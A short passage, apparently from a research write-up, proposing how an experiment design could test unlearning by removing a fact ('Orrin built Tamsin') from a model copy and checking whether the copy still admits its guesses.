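The same design could test unlearning. Researchers would remove the statement that Orrin built Tamsin from the first copy instead of correcting it. They would confirm that it was gone with questions in several formats and a relearning test, then check whether the copy still admitted its guesses. If it did, removing a fact would not be enough to remove a tendency that began with it.
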